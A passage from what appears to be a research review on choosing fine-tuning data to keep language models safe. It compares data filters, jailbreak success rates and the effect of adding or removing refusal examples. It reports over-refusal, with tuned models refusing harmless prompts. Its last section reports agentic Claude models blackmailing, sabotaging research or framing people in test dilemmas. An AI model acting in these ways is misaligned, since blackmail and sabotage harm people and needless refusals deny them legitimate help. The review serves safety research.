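| He and colleagues' score | 46.3 / 63.6 | 35.3 / 55.7 | 49.0 / 47.6 | 9.3 / 71.7 |
| SafeTulu | 37.0 / 65.1 | 30.3 / 67.1 | 41.3 / 51.1 | 7.0 / 66.5 |

SafeTulu had the lowest attack success rate on all four models, 2.7 to 15 points below random removal. It was also 2.7 to 6 points below random removal under a jailbreak that spreads the request over several turns. The 22% reduction that Reddy and colleagues report is relative, from 47.7% to 37.0%. Over-refusal did not rise consistently. The paper doesn't specify whether the starting models were base or chat versions, so it is hard to tell whether filtering preserved existing refusals or helped the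 models learn new ones.

The filter removed Tulu 3's own safety examples at about twice the overall rate, including 39.4% of WildJailbreak and 41.0% of WildGuardMix, two large safety subsets. This may have happened because the reference set contains only unsafe responses. Without safe responses for contrast, a refusal can look risky just because it answers a similar request. In one pair of examples, the filter removed a stock refusal and kept a longer one that suggested a legal alternative.

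Stricter filtering did not help. On Llama-3.2-1B, discarding 40% of the data gave an attack success rate of 39.0%, about the same as no filtering. Reddy and colleagues think a filter this strict begins to remove data that supports safety, which could be one reason for the result, but they did not test this.

### The cost in helpfulness

He and colleagues also measured how selecting the least risky examples affected accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 18.4% of the test questions correctly before tuning, 21.0% after tuning on 100 random GSM8K examples and 19.2% after tuning on the 100 least risky. The attack success rate was 41.0% with the random examples and 19.4% with the least risky ones. They call the accuracies similar, and a test of 500 questions can't reliably detect a difference of 1.8 points. But if the difference is real, selecting the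 least risky examples reduced the accuracy gain from tuning from 2.6 points to 0.8.

Filtering a larger dataset seems to reduce task performance less. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LARF, which works much like DataShield. It finds the layer that most affects how often the model refuses, then compares each example's activations there with those of harmful answers and refusals. The researchers discarded the riskiest 2,000 of 10,000 examples from datasets of code, medical questions and mathematics, and tuned three aligned models on the rest. Scores on the matching tests were within 0.7 points of those after removing examples at random.

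The safety benefit was also small. Compared with random removal, LARF lowered the attack success rate by an average of 2.7 points, ranging from 0 to 6. SEAL did worse than random removal in four of the nine comparisons, and He and colleagues' score did worse in three.

Results from different papers are hard to combine, even when the setups look the same. After tuning on 1,000 random Dolly examples, Llama-3.1's attack success rate on DirectHarm4 was 21.50% in Zhang and colleagues' study and 54.00% in the LARF study. Both figures are averages over three draws, and both studies used Llama Guard 3 as the judge.

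Reddy and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether selecting data for safety reduces general capability. They ran six tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and instruction following on each of four models. SafeTulu never scored more than 1.6 points below random removal in the 24 comparisons.

Most of these tests have short, checkable answers, so they could miss a decline in conversation or long-form writing, where a filter that discards open-ended questions would be most likely to do harm. Shen and colleagues did compare open-ended answers. In their harmless-data experiment, SEAL's win rate on ordinary requests was 49.8% against the model tuned on all the data, practically a tie. Zhang and colleagues report no measure of helpfulness for DataShield.

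### Whether quality scores favour risky examples

The direct measurement comes from the DataMan study of quality cuts. Li and colleagues mixed 100 examples that He and colleagues' method had flagged as risky with 1,900 other harmless ones, and the top-rated 30% of the mixture contained 88 of the flagged examples, while the top-rated 10% contained 32. If quality and risk were unrelated, the expected numbers would be 30 and 10. The overlap can be expressed as a ratio:

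$$E=\frac{\text{share of flagged examples kept}}{\text{share of all examples kept}}$$

A value of 1 means that quality filtering is unrelated to risk, and a value below 1 means that it helps remove risky examples. Here $E$ is 2.9 at the looser cut and 3.2 at the stricter one. This shows a clear conflict between quality and safety, but the evidence comes from one quality model and only 100 flagged examples.

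In the medical comparison, by contrast, Li and colleagues found that answers with high reward-model scores did less damage than answers with low scores. Whether quality and safety rankings agree may therefore depend on the dataset.

For IFD and Deita, the conflict is an inference from the kinds of example they select. Both often select open-ended questions with long responses, which DataShield ranks as riskiest. In Dolly, DataShield ranked classification, information extraction and questions about a given passage as least risky. In information extraction and passage questions, the instruction contains most of the answer, which gives the example a low IFD. IFD would therefore tend to discard the examples that DataShield ranks as safest.

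LARF's ranking of Alpaca supports this inference. The 1,000 examples it ranked riskiest had responses averaging 333 to 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole dataset. Between 52% and 87% of those responses were written point by point, compared with 28% overall.

Reddy and colleagues' results fit less well. Their filter tended to remove direct answers, such as simple coding tasks and short arithmetic stories, and to keep more elaborate reasoning. The removed examples were clearly shorter than the kept ones in six of eleven subsets of Tulu 3. Selecting for complex instructions might therefore produce choices similar to this filter's but different from DataShield's. Length alone is a poor guide to risk. The most useful next step would be to compute IFD, Deita and several safety scores on the same dataset and compare the rankings.

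### The need for reference examples

Each of these methods takes its safety signal from examples that someone has already labelled or assumed to be safe or harmful.

| Method | Reference examples |
|---|---|
| He and colleagues' score | 10 harmful requests, each with a harmful and a safe answer |
| SEAL | About 112,000 ordinary examples, treated as safe |
| LARF | Harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and harmless requests that test over-refusal |
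| DataShield | 100 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal |
| SafeTulu | 43,469 unsafe responses |

These methods still need safety-specific data, but they use it to select training examples rather than as training data. Ten or a hundred pairs may be enough to rank a whole dataset, but any gaps in these reference examples affect the ranking. The top 100 examples selected by He and colleagues changed when they replaced reference examples about illegal activities with ones about hate speech. Li and colleagues acknowledge that LARF depends on the quality and composition of its reference set. They also argue that SEAL's safe set is so large that it must contain some damaging examples.

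Reference examples in a selector also can't fully replace safety examples in the training set, because a selector can't add refusals that the pool lacks. When Shen and colleagues added safety examples, about 3% of the data, to SEAL's selection from their contaminated mixture, the win rate on HEx-PHI rose from 69.3% to 77.3% for Llama-3 and from 61.5% to 64.9% for Merlinite.

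## Adding and removing safety examples

Removing the safety examples from a carefully curated training mixture can make a model much less safe while barely affecting its other abilities, and adding a few hundred of them to ordinary instruction data makes a model much safer. Some general datasets already contain refusals, so a quality-based selector might keep enough of them to have the same effect, but no one has shown this in a published training recipe.

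### LIMA's thirteen refusals

*LIMA* is usually cited as evidence that a small amount of excellent data is enough, but its thousand examples include refusals that the team wrote itself. Most of the examples came from internet forums and were selected by strict rules. A Stack Exchange answer, for example, needed a score of at least 10 and at least 1,200 characters, which would have excluded any short refusal. The team then added 13 prompts with toxic or malicious content and wrote responses that refused some or all of each request and explained why.

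The resulting 65-billion-parameter model responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. It refused outright to give a celebrity's address, but was more likely to give an unsafe answer when the malicious intent was only implied.

Ten prompts are too few for a precise estimate, and the 95% confidence interval for 6 out of 10 is about 26% to 88%. The team also didn't train a model without the 13 examples, so we don't know how many of the safe responses were due to them.

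### From 100 to 2,000 safety examples

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of adding different numbers of safety examples. They tuned LLaMA-7B on 20,000 random examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca, then repeated the training with 100 to 2,000 safety examples added. They made these by turning questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers into instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the safe responses, most of which were refusals.

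Without the added examples, 44 of the first 50 responses to malicious instructions were unsafe, so any refusals in the Alpaca sample were too few or too weak to teach the model to refuse.

A separate model rated how harmful the responses were on a scale from 0 to 4. The ratings began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000 were enough to reduce them substantially. The results were similar for LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B. The table gives LLaMA-7B's results on three tests of reading and common-sense reasoning, and its AlpacaEval win rate on 300 prompts.

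| Safety examples | Share of data | BoolQ | OpenBookQA | PIQA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.2 | 34.8 | 79.7 | 30.2 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 76.9 | 34.2 | 79.7 | 31.2 |
| 300 | 1.5% | 77.2 | 34.6 | 79.7 | 31.8 |
| 500 | 2.4% | 77.1 | 34.8 | 79.5 | 34.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.8% | 77.2 | 35.2 | 79.3 | 30.8 |
| 1,500 | 7.0% | 77.3 | 34.6 | 79.8 | 33.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.1% | 77.1 | 34.6 | 79.3 | 33.0 |

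None of these scores declined as the number of safety examples grew. A reward model rated the original model's answers to ordinary instructions higher only slightly more often than chance.

Training on harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") protected the model less well against malicious instructions than training on harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house"). Refusals that happen to be in a general dataset may therefore give uneven protection, because nobody has checked which kinds of request they cover. Bianchi and colleagues tested only plain requests, so their results don't show how many examples a model would need to resist jailbreaks.

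### Over-refusal

With 2,000 safety examples in its training data, the model treated more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts as dangerous. One of the prompts was "Where can I shoot a photo?" Bianchi and colleagues suspect the training data contained too few harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

More recent studies have found the same trade-off. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) found that adding more safety data improved safety by less and less, while over-refusal kept rising. A small subset chosen to cover different kinds of harm and response worked better. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an extreme case. Training Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests cut its rate of unsafe responses across a broader set of tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but raised its over-refusal rate on XSTest from 2% to 74%.

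The balance between refusals and ordinary examples matters, as well as the number of refusals. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers increased its safety data to 1,539 refusals without adding general data. The share of general data in the mixture fell from about 49% to 10.6%, and over-refusal nearly doubled. Restoring that share fixed most of the problem, but the model still refused some people who wanted to help a friend in crisis until it was trained on more examples of that kind. These comparisons used only 34 over-refusal prompts.

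A selector could upset this balance in either direction. If it discarded most ordinary examples but kept most refusals, the model might start refusing harmless requests even though nobody had added any refusals.

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) suggests that training on both harmful requests and harmless lookalikes can largely avoid the trade-off. The researchers removed the refusals from the Tulu 2 mixture and added WildJailbreak, a dataset that contains both kinds of request, some of them written like jailbreaks. On WildJailbreak's own test, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model answered 1.7% of the jailbreak-style harmful requests and refused 1.6% of the jailbreak-style harmless ones. It did less well on another jailbreak test, refusing 86.8% of requests.

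The wording of safety responses also affects false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* compared responses that only explain why a request is harmful with responses that contain a refusal statement. The explanations led to fewer false refusals at every dataset size from 256 to 2,048 examples. Quality scores may help here, since a score that rewards detail would rank an explanation above a stock refusal.

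### Removing the safety data from Tulu 3

*Tulu 3* (2024) provides the most direct test of whether good general data can replace safety examples. The team drew its training mixture from sources chosen for quality and diversity, with most responses written by people or by strong models such as GPT-4o. About 12% of the mixture (110,983 examples) comes from three datasets on safety and noncompliance. Many of these examples show refusals, but others contain harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, or requests too incomplete for a model to answer properly.

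The team tuned Llama-3.1-8B on the whole mixture and then on versions that each left out one part. The safety score is an average over six tests, and the last column averages the eleven other tests, including TruthfulQA. "Persona data" means synthetic problems written from the viewpoint of imaginary users, and WildChat consists of real conversations with GPT-4.

| Part left out | Safety | TruthfulQA | Eleven other tests |
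|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.1 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| Safety data | 74.7 | 45.5 | 56.5 |
| WildChat | 95.2 | 45.2 | 55.6 |
| Persona data | 93.9 | 48.9 | 55.3 |
| Mathematics data | 93.5 | 47.1 | 55.0 |

Without the safety data, the safety score fell by 18.4 points. If the score is the percentage of prompts handled correctly, the failure rate rose to more than 3.5 times its earlier level, from 6.9% to 25.3%. No other test score changed by more than 2 points, and six of the eleven fell slightly, so the safety data does not seem to have reduced the model's other abilities.

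The smaller training set can't explain the drop in safety. WildChat has 100,000 examples, nearly as many as the safety datasets, and leaving it out raised the safety score. Chance variation between runs probably doesn't explain the drop either. Across five random seeds, the average over all twelve tests ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1, while the fall in safety alone would lower that average by 1.5 points.

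The drop may overstate the effect on unfamiliar requests. In two of the safety datasets, the team found prompts that overlapped with the safety tests and removed them. The remaining training prompts may still resemble the test prompts more closely than real users' requests do.

The experiment also suggests that safety examples have little effect on truthfulness. Removing them lowered the TruthfulQA score by only 1.3 points, well within the margin of error. In a separate experiment, the score fell as the team trained on larger samples of the full mixture. A developer who wants a model to be both truthful and safe will probably need a different kind of data for each goal.

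### Refusals that come with general data

The best argument for relying on quality selection is that a model needs few safety examples and general data often contains some by accident. Bianchi and colleagues found a likely example in Guanaco, a model tuned on Open Assistant conversations, which gave unsafe responses to 24 of 50 malicious instructions, compared with 44 for the Alpaca-tuned model. Models can also learn to refuse from ChatGPT's responses, and some newer base models refuse harmful requests before any tuning.

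Tulu 3 also seems to support this argument. Even without the safety data, the tuned model scored 74.7, close to the 75.2 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's aligned version of the same base model. A developer satisfied with that level of safety might see no need for separate safety data.

But the removal experiment also shows that such a developer would give up a lot of safety. Without the safety data, the model failed far more often, even though the mixture still had 100,000 GPT-4 conversations, which presumably included refusals. Guanaco also did poorly, giving 24 unsafe responses out of 50, including suggestions for planning a terrorist attack. The comparison with the Alpaca model isn't exact, because Guanaco had a system prompt asking for helpful and polite answers.

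Models tuned on general data also vary widely in safety. *Tulu 3* tested other 8-billion-parameter models tuned from Llama 3 or 3.1 on public mixtures. Their safety scores were 43.5 for RLHFlow SFT V2, 47.8 for MAmmoTH2 and 70.7 for Tulu 2. Choosing between the RLHFlow and Tulu 2 mixtures by average performance would have meant choosing the less safe one, because RLHFlow averaged 56.0 over all twelve tests and Tulu 2 averaged 48.3.

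A selector is also limited by the number of refusals in its pool. If refusals make up a share $r$ of the pool and the selector keeps them at $E$ times the overall rate, their share of the selected data is

$$r_{\text{selected}}=E\,r$$

Suppose 0.5% of the pool is refusals and the developer wants them to make up 3% of the selected data, roughly the amount Bianchi and colleagues recommend. The selector would have to keep refusals at six times the overall rate. Of the four main selectors, only LESS can target refusals, and the developer would still have to supply safety examples for it to do so.

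Reddy and colleagues tested a content filter on Tulu 3 and found that it did little to prevent jailbreaks, so removing unsafe content is not a substitute either.

### Open training recipes since 2025

Recent open recipes combine quality filtering with dedicated safety data. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models whose developers heavily filtered their instruction data, removing incomplete reasoning, repetitive text and code that failed its tests. They still reused Tulu 3's safety prompts, with new responses from DeepSeek-R1. These prompts make up about 4% of the examples for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model (89,642 of 2.27 million).

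Before settling on this mixture, the developers added each category of data separately to a base set of 100,000 examples. Every dataset helped on at least one test, so they kept at least part of each.

The 7-billion-parameter Olmo model had a safety score of 65.8 after instruction tuning and 70.7 after two further stages of training. OpenThinker3-7B, whose training data comes from the OpenThoughts3 collection of mathematics, science and coding problems, scored 31.6. On the MATH test, it scored 94.5, close to the Olmo model's 95.1. About two-fifths of the Olmo model's instruction data comes from the same collection. Well-chosen reasoning problems can evidently produce a capable model that is not safe, although the two models were trained too differently to attribute the whole safety gap to the safety examples.

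Later training can affect safety as much as the instruction data does. Extending reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model raised its safety score from 68.8 to 83.6. Later training stages lowered the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model's score from 93.1 to 85.5. A safety score measured right after instruction tuning may not apply to the finished model.

*MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes a separate training stage for safety. After choosing the general instruction data by measuring the effect of leaving out each part, the developers trained the model on synthetic examples about safety and its own identity, accepting lower benchmark scores as a trade-off.

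Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing quality filtering alone in *Fixing It in Post*. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to rate the instructions and responses in Tulu 3 and in SmolTalk, another large instruction dataset. In their first attempt, they sampled about 100,000 examples from each and kept only those with excellent instructions and high-scoring responses, which left about 80,000 in total. Llama-3.1-8B generally did better when trained on this set than on the Tulu 3 sample, but much worse at coding.

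Selecting examples by task type as well as quality addressed this weakness. The resulting dataset, TuluTalk, is 14% smaller than Tulu 3 and matches or beats both of its source datasets on important benchmarks. AlpaGasus had a similar weakness in coding, and refusals could suffer in the same way.

But Djuhera and colleagues used 14 benchmarks of general ability and coding, so their results don't show whether refusals suffered too. They found almost no correlation between safety labels and quality ratings. A quality filter might therefore keep safety examples at about the average rate, in which case TuluTalk's refusals would come largely from the safety data already in Tulu 3. This is uncertain because a safe/unsafe label doesn't distinguish a refusal from an ordinary harmless answer.

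Training recipes with dedicated safety data can still cause over-refusal. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested models on sensitive and benign questions about 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones. In both the Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 families, this gap widened with each stage of training after instruction tuning. The gap did not consistently widen or narrow with model size, so the researchers attribute the differences to the training recipe.

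### Selecting the best safety examples

Quality also varies within safety data. Liu, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *Pharmacist*, developed a selector for safety examples that should make refusals survive later tuning on data that contains some harmful examples. It gives every safety example a weight $\gamma_i(w)$ and searches for the weights that solve

$$\min_w f\big(\theta^*(w)-\alpha\nabla h(\theta^*(w))\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(w)=\arg\min_\theta\sum_i\gamma_i(w)\,g_i(\theta)$$

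Here $g_i$ is the loss on safety example $i$, $h$ is the loss on a set of 200 harmful examples, and $f$ is the loss on 200 validation examples. The inner problem trains a model on the weighted safety data. The outer problem moves that model a distance $\alpha$ in the direction that makes harmful answers more likely, then measures its loss on the validation examples. An example gets a high weight if training on it helps the model withstand this simulated attack.

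Solving the problem exactly would require a lot of computation, so the method takes a single training step each round instead of fully training the inner model. It also ignores the second-order effects of the weights.

To test the method, Liu and colleagues first trained Llama-2-7B on safety examples. They then tuned it on 1,000 examples, mostly school mathematics problems, with 0% to 30% of the 1,000 being harmful. The table gives the percentage of unsafe responses to 1,000 malicious prompts. The comparison method TaskVary picks the safety examples least similar to the later training data. All selectors chose 5,000 of 11,604 examples from BeaverTails and 2,500 of 5,018 from RepNoise-Refusal.

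| Safety data | BeaverTails, 0% harmful | BeaverTails, 30% harmful | RepNoise-Refusal, 0% harmful | RepNoise-Refusal, 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.5 | 65.1 | 2.3 | 54.0 |
| Random | 59.7 | 68.7 | 3.4 | 56.6 |
| TaskVary | 76.0 | 76.4 | 4.9 | 57.4 |
| Pharmacist | 55.7 | 65.6 | 2.2 | 53.4 |

Pharmacist's unsafe rate on BeaverTails, averaged over five levels of harmful data, was 61.6%, compared with 65.1% for random selection and 76.7% for TaskVary. On RepNoise-Refusal, the averages were 25.9% for Pharmacist, 29.5% for random selection and 29.3% for TaskVary. Pharmacist roughly matched the full dataset in both cases and cut the BeaverTails training time from about 3 hours to 1.3. It also beat random selection by 2.7 to 4 points on Gemma-2-9B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B when 10% of the later data was harmful.

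The choice of dataset matters far more than the choice of examples within it. When the later data was entirely harmless, the model trained on all of BeaverTails gave unsafe responses 57.5% of the time, while the model trained on fewer than half as many safety examples from RepNoise-Refusal did so 2.3% of the time. When 30% of the later data was harmful, the gap shrank to 11 percentage points, which was still about three times the benefit of selecting examples with Pharmacist instead of at random.

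*DataRx* (2026) also found that BeaverTails was poor safety data. When its researchers tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, adding more BeaverTails examples made the model less safe. A few examples from another safety dataset, Aegis, greatly reduced the attack success rate, although adding more sometimes raised it again. The researchers attribute these results to noisy examples in BeaverTails and narrow coverage in the selected Aegis examples. The number of safety examples in a mixture can therefore be a misleading guide to how safe the tuned model will be.

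Liu and colleagues did not test AlpaGasus, IFD or Deita on the safety data, so we don't know whether a general quality score could have picked equally good examples. They also did not measure over-refusal, and a selector that favours the most resistant refusals could increase it.

### Examples that explain the right choice

A developer can also improve safety data by rewriting the responses, and at Anthropic this worked much better than filtering. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model working as an agent could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, which evidently did not prepare it for acting with tools.

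The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the misbehaviour rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions to consider ethics carefully, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses explained the ethical reasons for the choice, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. The difference persisted with datasets of equal size.

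In each example of their best dataset, the user, rather than the model, faces the dilemma. The user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or evading oversight and asks for advice, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer. Three million tokens of this data were as effective as 85 million tokens of the improved test-like dilemmas, which had reduced misbehaviour to about 1%.

The advice data also produced better results on a separate automated audit of the model's behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve the audit results, so it mostly taught the model to behave well in that kind of test. A safety selector that uses test-like examples as its target could have the same problem.

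These results may not apply to refusals in small open models. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two classes of Claude model that had already been trained extensively, and they say they have no systematic evidence about other scales. The advice data also took more work to produce than a set of stock refusals. Claude wrote and revised each prompt, drafted a response and then rewrote the response to fit Anthropic's written principles for the model. Without this final rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of about 1%.

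The researchers also filtered the original test-like dilemmas by quality, using the preference model from Claude's training, which scores responses much as a reward model does. This worked even less well than the simple filter that had reduced misbehaviour to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was a poor judge of appropriate behaviour in these situations.
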